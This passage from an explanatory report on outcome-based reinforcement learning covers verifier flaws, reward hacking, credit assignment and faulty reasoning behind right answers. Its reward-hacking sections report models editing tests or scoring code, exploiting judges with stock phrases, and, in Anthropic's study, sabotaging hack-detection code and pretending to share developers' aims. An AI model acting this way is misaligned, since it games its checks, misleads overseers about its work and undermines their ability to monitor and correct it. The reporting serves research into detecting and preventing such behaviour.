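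If 30% of the answers are correct at the start, 69% are wrong and 1% happen to contain the phrase without a correct solution, the average reward is 0.24 + 0.069 + 0.01, or about 0.32. Correct work and the trick both earn more than that, so both become more common and accuracy rises for a while, but the trick has the larger advantage. When half the answers are correct and half use the trick, the average reward is 0.9. Correct work now earns less than the average, so GRPO gives it a negative advantage and makes it less probable.

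An audit before training would give little warning, because with those starting shares the false positive rate is about 0.11 and the signal is 0.69, almost the same as before. Once every wrong answer uses the trick, the false positive rate is 1 and the signal is 1 − 1 − 0.2, or −0.2. This drop comes entirely from the change in the answers, since the verifier is the same program at both points.

False negatives make tricks more attractive. Honest correct work earns 1 − b on average, so a trick earns more if the verifier accepts it at a higher rate than 1 − b. If the verifier rejects 20% of correct work, a trick has to succeed more than 80% of the time to earn more than honest work, but if it rejects 60%, a trick that succeeds half the time already does.

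Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how a verifier's blind spots affect training on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer. They trained small models with deliberately damaged verifiers. In one set of runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word. With an undamaged verifier, accuracy reached 85.6%. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

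The two words had different effects because of what the model wrote along with them. A model can write "Certainly" at the start of a correct solution, so learning the word did no direct harm. But soon nearly every answer earned full reward, and the model stopped improving because a group of identical rewards produces no update. With "python", the model started to write code it could not run and to make up the output. Rewarding the word also rewarded this habit, and the model lost the ability to do the sums.

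The verifier's error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and accuracy levelled off. When the researchers changed the verifier to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, because it pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. Reliability also mattered. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model did not learn to exploit a word that the verifier accepted only half the time.

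Even severe false negatives did less harm. When one verifier rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then learned to do the sums, but later than usual. False negatives can still block progress if the policy cannot avoid them, for example when a verifier rejects every answer in a whole subject.

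Egashira and colleagues planted these flaws, but policies also find flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the verifier was a language model that tended to accept phrases that typically open a solution. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were one such phrase. Policies can also learn to exploit judges that grade each step.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a milder case at OpenAI, where a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned such creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of these models' outputs to train further models, which picked up the same habit.

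### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of **reward hacking**, which is gaining reward through a flaw in the check without doing the task as intended. Their definition compares the true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a **proxy**, the measured quantity that stands in for it. The pair is *hackable* if one policy can earn more than another on the proxy but less on the true reward.

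The verifier with the blind spot meets this definition. Switching from a policy that is always right to one that always uses the trick raises the proxy reward from 0.8 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.

A proxy is *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost impossible. Among all policies that choose actions by probability, as language models do, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant reward is the same for every policy, so a model can't learn from it.

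The theorem shows only that a harmful pair of policies exists among all possible ones, and training may never come near it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the definition is strict, and proves that its own repaired rewards are unhackable within a set of just two policies, the trained one and a reference. In practice, developers need to know which flaws their policy is likely to reach.

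In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. **Goodhart's law** is now better known in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the blind-spot example, the measure was the verifier's marks, which matched correctness fairly well on ordinary answers but stopped matching it because training selected for the marks.

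*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides hacks into two broad, overlapping kinds. Sometimes the scoring rule is flawed, as when the shop's balance leaves out unpaid bills. In other cases the rule is reasonable, but the environment lets the agent get around it, for example by changing the file that holds the balance. Developers can address the first kind by changing what earns reward, and the second by fixing bugs and putting tighter limits on what the agent can do.

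### Flawed tests and cheating in code

Programming offers the best evidence on real tasks because it is a major area of training and researchers can inspect both the tests and the models' work. One widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model must fix a reported issue, and hidden tests from the project check whether the fix works. OpenAI selected the 500 from 1,699 candidates in 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each candidate for faults.

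Many faults remained in SWE-bench Verified after that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. The audited problems were chosen because they were hard for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole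 benchmark. But even if all 362 problems outside the audit are perfect, the 82 faulty ones are 16% of the full set.

The same benchmark also accepts wrong fixes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a program searched for faulty fixes that would still pass, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled problems.

OpenAI found that models could sometimes pass the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, but developers build many training tasks in the same way. A policy trained on tests like these would get more reward by guessing what the tests require than by fixing the bug as described.

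*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tests the extreme case with coding tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, so every pass is proof of cheating. In the formula, *b* is 1 and honest work earns no reward. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. These tasks put unusual pressure on a model, so they measure how readily it exploits tests when honest work fails. They are weaker evidence of how often it cheats when an honest solution is available.

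METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found models cheating on solvable tasks. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models changing the tests or scoring code, finding the answer that the scorer used for comparison, and interfering with the measurement of running time. In HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs. On one of those tasks, o3 hacked in every run.

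METR suggests that the gap arose because o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. METR's detection methods probably missed some cases of reward hacking. o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations, so METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what the model had learned in training.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all reward hacking. After one hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time. On one task, asking o3 to use only the methods that the designer had probably intended didn't reduce hacking. It planned a hack in 16 of 20 runs without that request and 19 of 20 with it, according to figures that MIRI reproduces. The difference is too small to conclude that the request made hacking more likely.

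### How hacking spreads

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn other harmful behavior. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to hack coding tasks, then trained it on real coding environments in which those hacks worked. The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also began to do harmful things that the training did not reward, such as cooperating with malicious requests and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

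One remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting, a method the researchers call *inoculation prompting*. The model still hacked almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer associated hacking with breaking rules, so learning to hack didn't make it more willing to break other rules. The researchers had also given the model knowledge of the hacks, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would hack and misbehave in this way without that help.

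Cheating can also pass from one model to another, because developers often train a new model on the recorded work of an older one. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which only 1.2% of these records contained hacks. Two of the six models trained on the records began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all.

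Agents that work together might also learn hacks from each other. A flaw in one check could then affect many other agents besides the one that found it.

### Would better tests solve the problem?

There is good evidence that developers can fix checker bugs. Gupta and Joshi report that tighter graders for tasks with software tools cut the rate of successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the agents completed just as many tasks. An automated repair process fixed 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60 in total. When researchers expanded the tests of one popular benchmark 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 29%, because the added tests caught faulty programs that had passed the original ones.

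Repairing a checker can introduce new errors. In one study, a language model wrote extra tests to stop wrong solutions from passing, but 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. SWE-bench Verified still contained at least 82 faulty problems after three expert reviews of each problem.

Developers can also look for flaws in a verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests verifiers on large numbers of generated answers, including wrong ones that a weak check might accept. It warns that finding no false positives among these answers doesn't rule them out on others. A policy in training produces answers that weren't in the test, and it produces more of whatever earns reward.

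A verifier's quality is hard to determine in advance. Gupta and Joshi cite one model-based verifier, used without an answer key, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Another group trained a judge to resist the tricks that had fooled it. The training prevented all eight collapses they had seen in earlier runs, but another search found new tricks that the improved judge accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

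A trusted checker can help even if it is impractical to use at every step. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing a collapse required a trusted check every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trick but learned to combine it with correct work.

Punishing a policy for hacks that a monitor detects is riskier than fixing the scoring program. METR warns that such training also rewards hacks the monitor misses, so the behaviour may become harder to see without becoming rarer. It suggests using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring program and then fixing it.

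The evidence suggests that developers can fix known flaws in checkers, often with little effort. It is much less clear whether they can fix flaws faster than a capable model finds new ones during long training. Most tests of stronger environments measured finished models rather than models in training. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. Each covered one task or a few models, and none trained agents on long tasks.

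Improving a check can fix only errors in the check. For example, a programmer can stop an agent that runs a shop from editing the shop's balance, and can make the verifier subtract unpaid bills. Neither change would stop the agent from being rewarded for profit it earned dishonestly, because the verifier would measure that profit correctly.

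## Whether a final result can teach the steps that led to it

Even an error-free verifier gives an episode only one number, and the episode may contain thousands of steps. **Credit assignment** means working out which of those steps caused the result. With only an outcome reward, the training algorithm does this by averaging over many episodes. Theorists can now state fairly precisely when this averaging works and when it makes good steps less frequent.

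### How a helpful step gains credit

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, a type of algorithm that makes the actions in well-rewarded episodes more probable. An outcome reward gives every step of an episode the same advantage, so training also makes the mistakes in a passing episode more probable and the good steps in a failing episode less probable.

Helpful steps still gain on average because they turn up more often in episodes that pass. Consider a policy that starts half of its answers to word problems by listing the known quantities. It passes 30% of the time when it makes the list and 10% of the time when it doesn't. In 1,000 episodes, the expected numbers are:

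| | Episodes | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the list | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Without the list | 500 | 50 | 450 |

The list appears in 50% of all episodes but in 75% of the successful ones. The overall pass rate is 20%, so the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.4. In a large group, GRPO therefore gives each pass an advantage of +2 and each failure an advantage of −0.5. Episodes with the list pass 30% of the time, so their average advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25, while episodes without it average −0.25. Training makes the list more common even though 70% of the episodes that contain it fail.

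If a habit doesn't affect the result, such as opening with "Let me think", training encourages it after successful attempts and discourages it after failed ones, and the two effects cancel out on average. The habit can still become more or less common by chance in a single batch.

This comparison could mislead in a classroom, because careful students might both list the quantities and make fewer slips, making the list look more useful than it is. Policy-gradient training partly avoids this error because the policy samples its next token. From the same starting text, whether it makes the list is random, much like the assignment of patients by coin toss in a clinical trial. A finite batch can still mislead by chance. The same parameters also control the policy's behaviour in many contexts, so an update that is right for one kind of problem can spread a habit to problems where it doesn't help.

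### The task-advantage ratio

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, made this comparison exact for a simplified language model. At each step, the model picks one skill from a fixed set, and the skill produces the next token. Their central quantity is the **task-advantage ratio** of a choice:

ratio = chance of passing if the policy makes the choice ÷ chance of passing if it doesn't

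For the list of known quantities, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training changes the score behind a choice's probability, on average, in proportion to:

share of successes with the choice × (1 − share of all episodes with it) × (1 − 1 ÷ ratio)

In the example, this is 0.75 × 0.5 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.25. It is also the list's share of successful episodes, 75%, minus its share of all episodes, 50%.

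Only the last factor can be negative, so the ratio alone determines whether training makes a choice more likely (above 1) or less likely (below 1). The other factors affect how fast its probability changes. If the policy always or never makes a choice, there is nothing to compare it with, and its probability doesn't change.

The ratio also measures how strongly success selects for a choice. The odds of finding the list are 1 to 1 among all episodes and 3 to 1 among successful ones. If each round of training made the policy match its successful episodes exactly, and the pass rates stayed at 30% and 10%, the odds would triple every round. The share of episodes that find the list would rise from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. Real updates are much smaller, but they push in the same direction.

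### When training suppresses a good step

The ratio depends on what the policy does after the step as well as on the step itself. Suppose a policy attempts a problem by setting up an equation half the time and by trying small numbers the other half. Setting up the equation is the better method, but the policy is so bad at algebra that it finishes correctly only 5% of the time. Trying small numbers works 15% of the time. The ratio for setting up the equation is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one third, and the method appears in only 25% of successful episodes, so training makes it rarer.

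If the same policy could finish the algebra 60% of the time, the ratio would be 4 and training would favour the equation, even though the verifier and the task would be unchanged. Training also improves the algebra, but only through episodes in which the policy sets up an equation, and in the original case these become less common with each update.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck in this way even on a trivial task. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the policy adds two digits. The verifier accepts "1 1" after either prompt but "2 2" only after a prompt of 1, so "1 1" always passes and "2 2" passes half the time.

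Let *p* be the probability that the policy writes 1 at each position. If it writes 1 first, it passes only by writing 1 again, which has probability *p*. If it writes 2 first, it passes only if it writes 2 again and was given the right prompt, which has probability (1 − *p*) ÷ 2. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore 2*p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which is above 1 only if *p* is above one third.

| Starting probability of writing 1 | Ratio for writing 1 | Pass rate before training | Pass rate after long training |
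|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 36% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 37.5% | 100% |

The two policies start with almost the same pass rate, but one learns the perfect answer and the other unlearns it. The average reward rises in both runs, so a developer who watched only the weaker policy's reward would see it improve steadily and then level off at 50%, with no sign that training had eliminated the better strategy.

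Unlike a real language model, the policy in this model can't adapt its choice to the prompt, and the result assumes very large batches. It shows that outcome training can settle on a poor strategy even when the verifier makes no errors. It doesn't show how often that happens in practice, though Barzilai and colleagues suggest it may help explain why training results vary so much between base models, the models developers start from.

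### How training time grows with the number of steps

When good steps raise the chance of passing, outcome rewards can teach long sequences at a reasonable pace. Barzilai and colleagues prove that in this case their simplified model learns the correct sequence in a number of updates that grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long takes about four times as many updates. With exponential growth, each added step would multiply the number of updates.

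The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The policy already has every skill it needs, and training changes only how often it picks each one.
- Some sequence of skills always passes the verifier.
- No two skills ever propose the same token.
- At every step, the correct skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α, where α is a fixed positive margin, and every other skill has a ratio below 1.

The last condition has to hold for the base model and for every policy that is at least as likely to choose the correct skill at each step. The number of updates is then at most proportional to:

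(1 + 1/α) × S² × log(S/m) ÷ m²

Here *S* is the number of steps, and *m* is the smaller of the failure rate that the developers will tolerate and the base model's probability of choosing the correct skill at its weakest step. A skill that the base model rarely uses is therefore slow to learn. If *m* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound grows more than a hundredfold.

The theorem measures training in updates, which can understate how many attempts training takes. The method learns only from successes, so it repeats each problem until an attempt passes. Suppose the policy picks the correct skill half the time, and each wrong choice halves the attempt's chance of passing. On a task with 20 steps, about 0.3% of attempts pass at first, so each success takes more than 300 attempts on average.

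This example satisfies the condition on the ratio. If each wrong choice multiplies the chance of passing by a number λ, the ratio for a correct choice is at least 1/λ, however long the task is. With λ at 0.5, the ratio is at least 2. Raising λ to 0.99 makes the task easier to pass because each mistake matters less, but it also makes the final result less useful for teaching the steps. The ratio may then be as low as 1.01, and the bound on the number of updates is 50 times as large.

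Some tasks give no credit for partial success. In a *parity* task, the policy reads a row of zeros and ones and must report whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even. It goes along the row and decides whether to count each digit. If any of these decisions is wrong, its answer is right only half the time, by chance. A correct decision therefore helps only when all the others are correct too.

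Barzilai and colleagues calculate that a policy that starts by deciding at random has a margin of 1 ÷ 2^(d − 1), where *d* is the number of positions. With 10 positions, a correct decision raises the pass rate from 50% to about 50.1%. With 30, the margin is less than two in a billion, so outcome training would take impractically long. Rewarding each decision separately would make the task easy.

Barzilai and colleagues doubt that such extreme cases are common when language models reason, because a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer and a mostly correct attempt can often recover. That seems reasonable for mathematics and code, but it is less clear for a project where several decisions must all be right before any of them improves the result.

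Rewarding only the final answer can teach a model the intermediate steps if enough of the training examples are easy. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task in which a small model sees two chains of linked points, shuffled together, and must name the last point of the chain that contains a given starting point. The reward depends only on that answer. They prove that the model learns to follow the links one by one if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. It can then follow longer chains too. Without enough of these easier examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow, and the model's policy barely changes even after exponentially long training.

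The task-advantage ratio suggests why. Following a link gives the right answer when the end is one link away, but when the end is 50 links away, it hardly changes the odds of a right answer for a policy that then moves at random. The proof covers a one-layer model on an artificial task, but Ran-Milo and colleagues also report supporting experiments with Qwen language models on mathematics.

Training a model on each step separately may not teach it to carry out the steps in sequence. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on single operations, such as one change to a short list of numbers, with training on series of operations, where the model has to carry each intermediate result forward. Training on single operations often improved performance on them but didn't reliably improve performance on the series. Training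 on the series greatly improved performance on the series and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations. These tasks are well suited to outcome training, since one wrong operation will usually make the final result wrong.

### What the results contain and what training extracts

The theory described so far covers one family of algorithms. It leaves open whether any method could work out the value of the steps from final results alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that final results often contain enough information to do this. Under standard assumptions about the data, the extra data needed to learn from outcomes instead of step rewards grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, rather than exponentially.

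The method finds the step values whose sums best match the recorded totals. Suppose an episode with steps A and B earns 5 in total, one with A and C earns 7, and one with B and C earns 6. Although no one scored the steps individually, only A = 3, B = 2 and C = 4 fit these totals.

Estimates like these could be wrong without affecting the totals if their errors cancelled out. For example, if A and B always appeared together, the method could overrate A by 1 and underrate B by 1 without changing any total. The proof shows that such errors can't persist when many different episodes pass through the same situation. Whatever came before it, the episodes continue in many different ways, so no single later part can cancel an earlier error in all of them.

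The guarantee therefore depends on *coverage*, which is how well the recorded episodes include the situations and choices that arise under the new policy. If a task has 20 two-way choices and the recorded policy makes each at random with equal odds, any particular sequence of choices appears in about one in a million episodes, but each single choice appears in half of them. Earlier theory often required coverage of whole sequences. The result from Jia and colleagues requires coverage only of single choices and the situations in which the policy makes them.

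They also note a limitation important for language models. If researchers treat each token as a choice, the situation is the entire text so far, and two episodes rarely share it. Covering the last choice then means covering the whole sequence, so most of the improvement disappears. The theorem is more useful where different histories lead to the same situation, as when two routes take a robot to the same spot. A simulated shop is somewhere in between, because many histories could lead to similar stock and cash, but the agent's record of its conversations would differ each time.

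Jia and colleagues' theorem is consistent with Barzilai and colleagues' finding that outcome training can get stuck. The theorem concerns what a suitable method could work out from data with good coverage, while the finding concerns what policy-gradient updates do with episodes that the policy generates itself.

The digit task shows how both can be true. In 1,000 episodes from the weaker policy, about 40 end in "1 1", and all of them pass. About 640 end in "2 2", and half of those pass. A table of these results would show that "1 1" is better. But the policy-gradient update adjusts the probability of each digit according to its average reward when the current policy chooses the other digit. Since the policy usually writes 2 next, a first digit of 1 usually fails. Each update then makes "1 1" rarer, so later episodes contain less evidence in its favour.

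The parity task has an even larger gap. Each result gives one equation about which positions count. With 30 positions, 40 results on random rows are almost always enough to solve the equations by ordinary algebra, but policy-gradient training can't combine the results this way. This fits Jia and colleagues' conclusion that any practical disadvantage of outcome rewards probably comes from the algorithms rather than a shortage of information.

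That conclusion has exceptions. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to an agent that gathers its own data by exploring. They again found that outcome rewards were almost as good as step rewards under a coverage condition. But they also constructed two-step problems in which even the best possible method needs far more episodes if it sees only the total reward instead of the reward for each step. The gap grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a choice, so even a short task can be hard to learn, depending on how its rewards combine.

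If developers can restart an episode from the middle, they can measure a step's effect more directly by running the policy many times from that point. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's *advantage*, meaning how much it raises the expected final reward compared with the policy's usual behaviour, can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. Rewarding the step with the expected final reward after it, without subtracting the usual level, can favour a worse policy.

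### How much information a result carries

Information theory puts a limit on what an algorithm can learn from one verdict. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the policy passes with probability *p*, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
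| 20% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

At a 1% pass rate, the rare success provides 6.6 bits of information because it is so unexpected, while each failure provides only about 0.014 bits.

Little of this information is about any particular step. In the known-quantities example, the pass rate is 20%, so each result carries 0.72 bits, but only 0.05 bits of that are about whether the episode included the list. The rest reflects everything else that affects success.

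*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares outcome training with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Ord estimated that each pre-training token supplies up to 16 bits of information at first and about 3 bits later. A reasoning episode might take more than 10,000 tokens to yield one bit, and Ord guessed that a long agent task might take a million. On these figures, outcome training supplies between a thousand and a million times less information than pre-training for the same computation.

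Ord listed several reasons for caution. The figures are upper limits, so they don't measure what a model learns. Much of the information in pre-training is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Developers can also replace pass-or-fail results with finer scores. The closing balance of the simulated shop could in principle carry many bits, but Ord doubted that a model could use more than a few of them, and some of the variation in the balance is due to luck. Ord's best guess was that outcome training produces great depth in the skills it targets but less of the breadth that came from pre-training.

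Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, also from 2025, reports experiments that fit the low estimate. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. In one run, the company trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest add-on, with about 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion, matched the results of training every parameter. On large supervised datasets, by contrast, small add-ons ran out of capacity.

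The experiment shows that the useful change from outcome training can fit in a tiny add-on, but a change that small can still be important. The same calculation gives DeepSeek's R1-Zero at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet its accuracy on competition problems rose fivefold.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) addresses this puzzle in replying to Ord and to Dwarkesh Patel, who had made a similar argument. The post accepts that outcome training supplies few bits but argues that they all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to it. As evidence, the post notes that training a model to imitate its own successful episodes token by token works less well than reinforcement learning, despite the denser feedback. It agrees with Patel that pre-training first has to raise the pass rate to a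 useful level, and concludes that outcome training works when the base model needs only a small change to reach the goal.

The post is explicitly speculative and doesn't measure how much of the feedback is useful. Its account does fit the theory of the task-advantage ratio, in which the base model already has the skills and training only changes how often it uses them. But information about success doesn't necessarily help with credit assignment. At the start of the parity task, the policy passes half the time, so each result carries one bit, the maximum. With 30 positions, a policy-gradient method still learns almost nothing from that result about any one decision.

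The number of bits per episode also isn't enough to predict how performance will improve with more computing power. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found from benchmark data on OpenAI's reasoning models that reinforcement learning typically needed 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much when answering. A fixed shortage of information per token would explain why training is slow throughout, but not why each further gain takes so much more computation than the last, which longer episodes could partly explain.

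### Steps that need judgement

An outcome reward doesn't require anybody to define good judgement. The developers of the simulated shop don't have to write down what makes a reply tactful or an order sensible. If tactful replies lead to more successful years, the policy can learn to write them. This gives outcome rewards an advantage over step rewards when experts can recognise a good decision but struggle to state a rule for it.

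The benefit does have to show up in the results. Suppose the developers count a year as a pass if the shop meets a profit target. One supplier in 50 is a fraud, and paying a fraudulent supplier makes the shop miss the target. Most human managers would consider it basic good sense to check a supplier's references. An agent that checks meets the target 51% of the time, and one that doesn't check meets it 50% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.02. By the formula for the number of updates, learning to check could take 34 times as long as learning a habit with a ratio of 3, if everything else were equal.

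Developers can change the simulation so that good judgement shows more clearly in the final result. If one supplier in five were a fraud, an agent that didn't check would meet the target only about 41% of the time, and the ratio would rise to about 1.25. The bound on the number of updates would fall by about 90%. But an agent trained among so many frauds may become too suspicious of honest suppliers.

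No amount of training can teach a good step whose benefit comes after the episode ends. Replacing a faulty product in the last week of December costs the shop money before the final reading, but the customer's loyalty brings in money the following year. The ratio for this choice is below 1, so training would suppress it even with perfect credit assignment.

Conversely, a step that an expert would reject gains credit if it raises the chance of passing. Barzilai and colleagues write that outcome training "does not inherently recover a ground-truth chain of thought", so a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

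## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

A correct answer can hide three separate faults in a model's **written reasoning**, the text it produces before its answer.

A **wrong step** is an error or an unjustified jump in a model's written reasoning. Suppose a model has to solve 10 − 2x = 4. It subtracts 10 from both sides and writes −2x = 6, when the right-hand side should be −6. It then divides by 2 instead of −2 and gets x = 3. The two sign errors cancel, so the answer is correct and the model receives an outcome reward of 1.

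An **idle step** is a reasoning step that does not affect the answer. For example, a model may write out correct algebra and then answer 3, but if the question alone had already determined that answer, the model would have answered 3 without the algebra.

A **misreported reason** is a false account of why the model chose its answer. For example, if the prompt mentions that a professor thinks x is 3, the model might answer 3 because of that hint but present the algebra as its reason.

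### Wrong steps behind right answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of outcome and process training. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For outcome training, they had the model attempt each problem 96 times, trained it on the attempts that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. For process training, they had the model imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. Annotators then looked for wrong steps in solutions with correct answers, covering 200 problems for each model.

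| | Outcome training | Process training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| At least one wrong step, among solutions with correct answers | 19.8% | 11.4% |

The two models' final-answer error rates differ by only about one percentage point. But combining the two rows gives roughly 61% of solutions right throughout for the outcome-trained model, compared with 69% for the other model. In one flawed solution, the model correctly worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2, which gave the right total for two days.

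The annotators often disagreed about steps. If we count only the errors that both annotators marked, the rate is 7.9% for the outcome-trained model and 4.8% for the model trained to imitate human solutions. If we count errors that either marked, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%. But imitating human solutions differs from being rewarded for good steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

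A model can also learn to recognise good steps from final answers. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the actual outcomes only 77% of the time. When a reward model also picked the final solutions, training on this model's scores instead of the answer check cut the rate of wrong steps among correct answers from 12.4% to 5.5%. This fits the theoretical result that outcomes contain information about steps that simpler training doesn't extract.

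More recent models make subtler mistakes. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on outcome rewards and sorted the flaws in its correct answers into six kinds:

| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s | 22 |
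| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writing the right value after a confused passage that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Error with no effect on the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

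The cancelling sign errors belong in the last row. Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A teacher might take off one mark for an unchecked condition, but a miracle step leaves out the most important part of the solution.

To measure the overall effect, Mang and colleagues compared two scores. *Standard Pass@N* is the chance that at least one of N attempts ends in the right answer. *Verified Pass@N* also requires that attempt's reasoning to be sound, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 2024 AIME, the standard score kept rising with more attempts, while the verified score began to level off at around 64 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the verified score was 26.7%, about 31 percentage points below the standard one.

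Miracle steps may come from memory. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems where it had produced miracle steps, and for 63% of those where its reasoning had other flaws. For comparison, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. This is only a correlation, but it fits Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that an older Qwen model could recite many benchmark problems.

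Larger models also reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 questions where all of the small model's correct answers came from faulty reasoning, so did 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These questions were unusually prone to the problem, so the rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a mark out of 10 from a reward model, which checked the whole solution against a rubric for that problem. Verified Pass@1,024 on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and the number of miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks used to train the reward model and judged the results. The researchers checked Gemini's judgements against those of human experts and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. Still, 17.6% of the solutions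 that received full marks from the reward model were flawed.

### Does outcome training favour sound reasoning?

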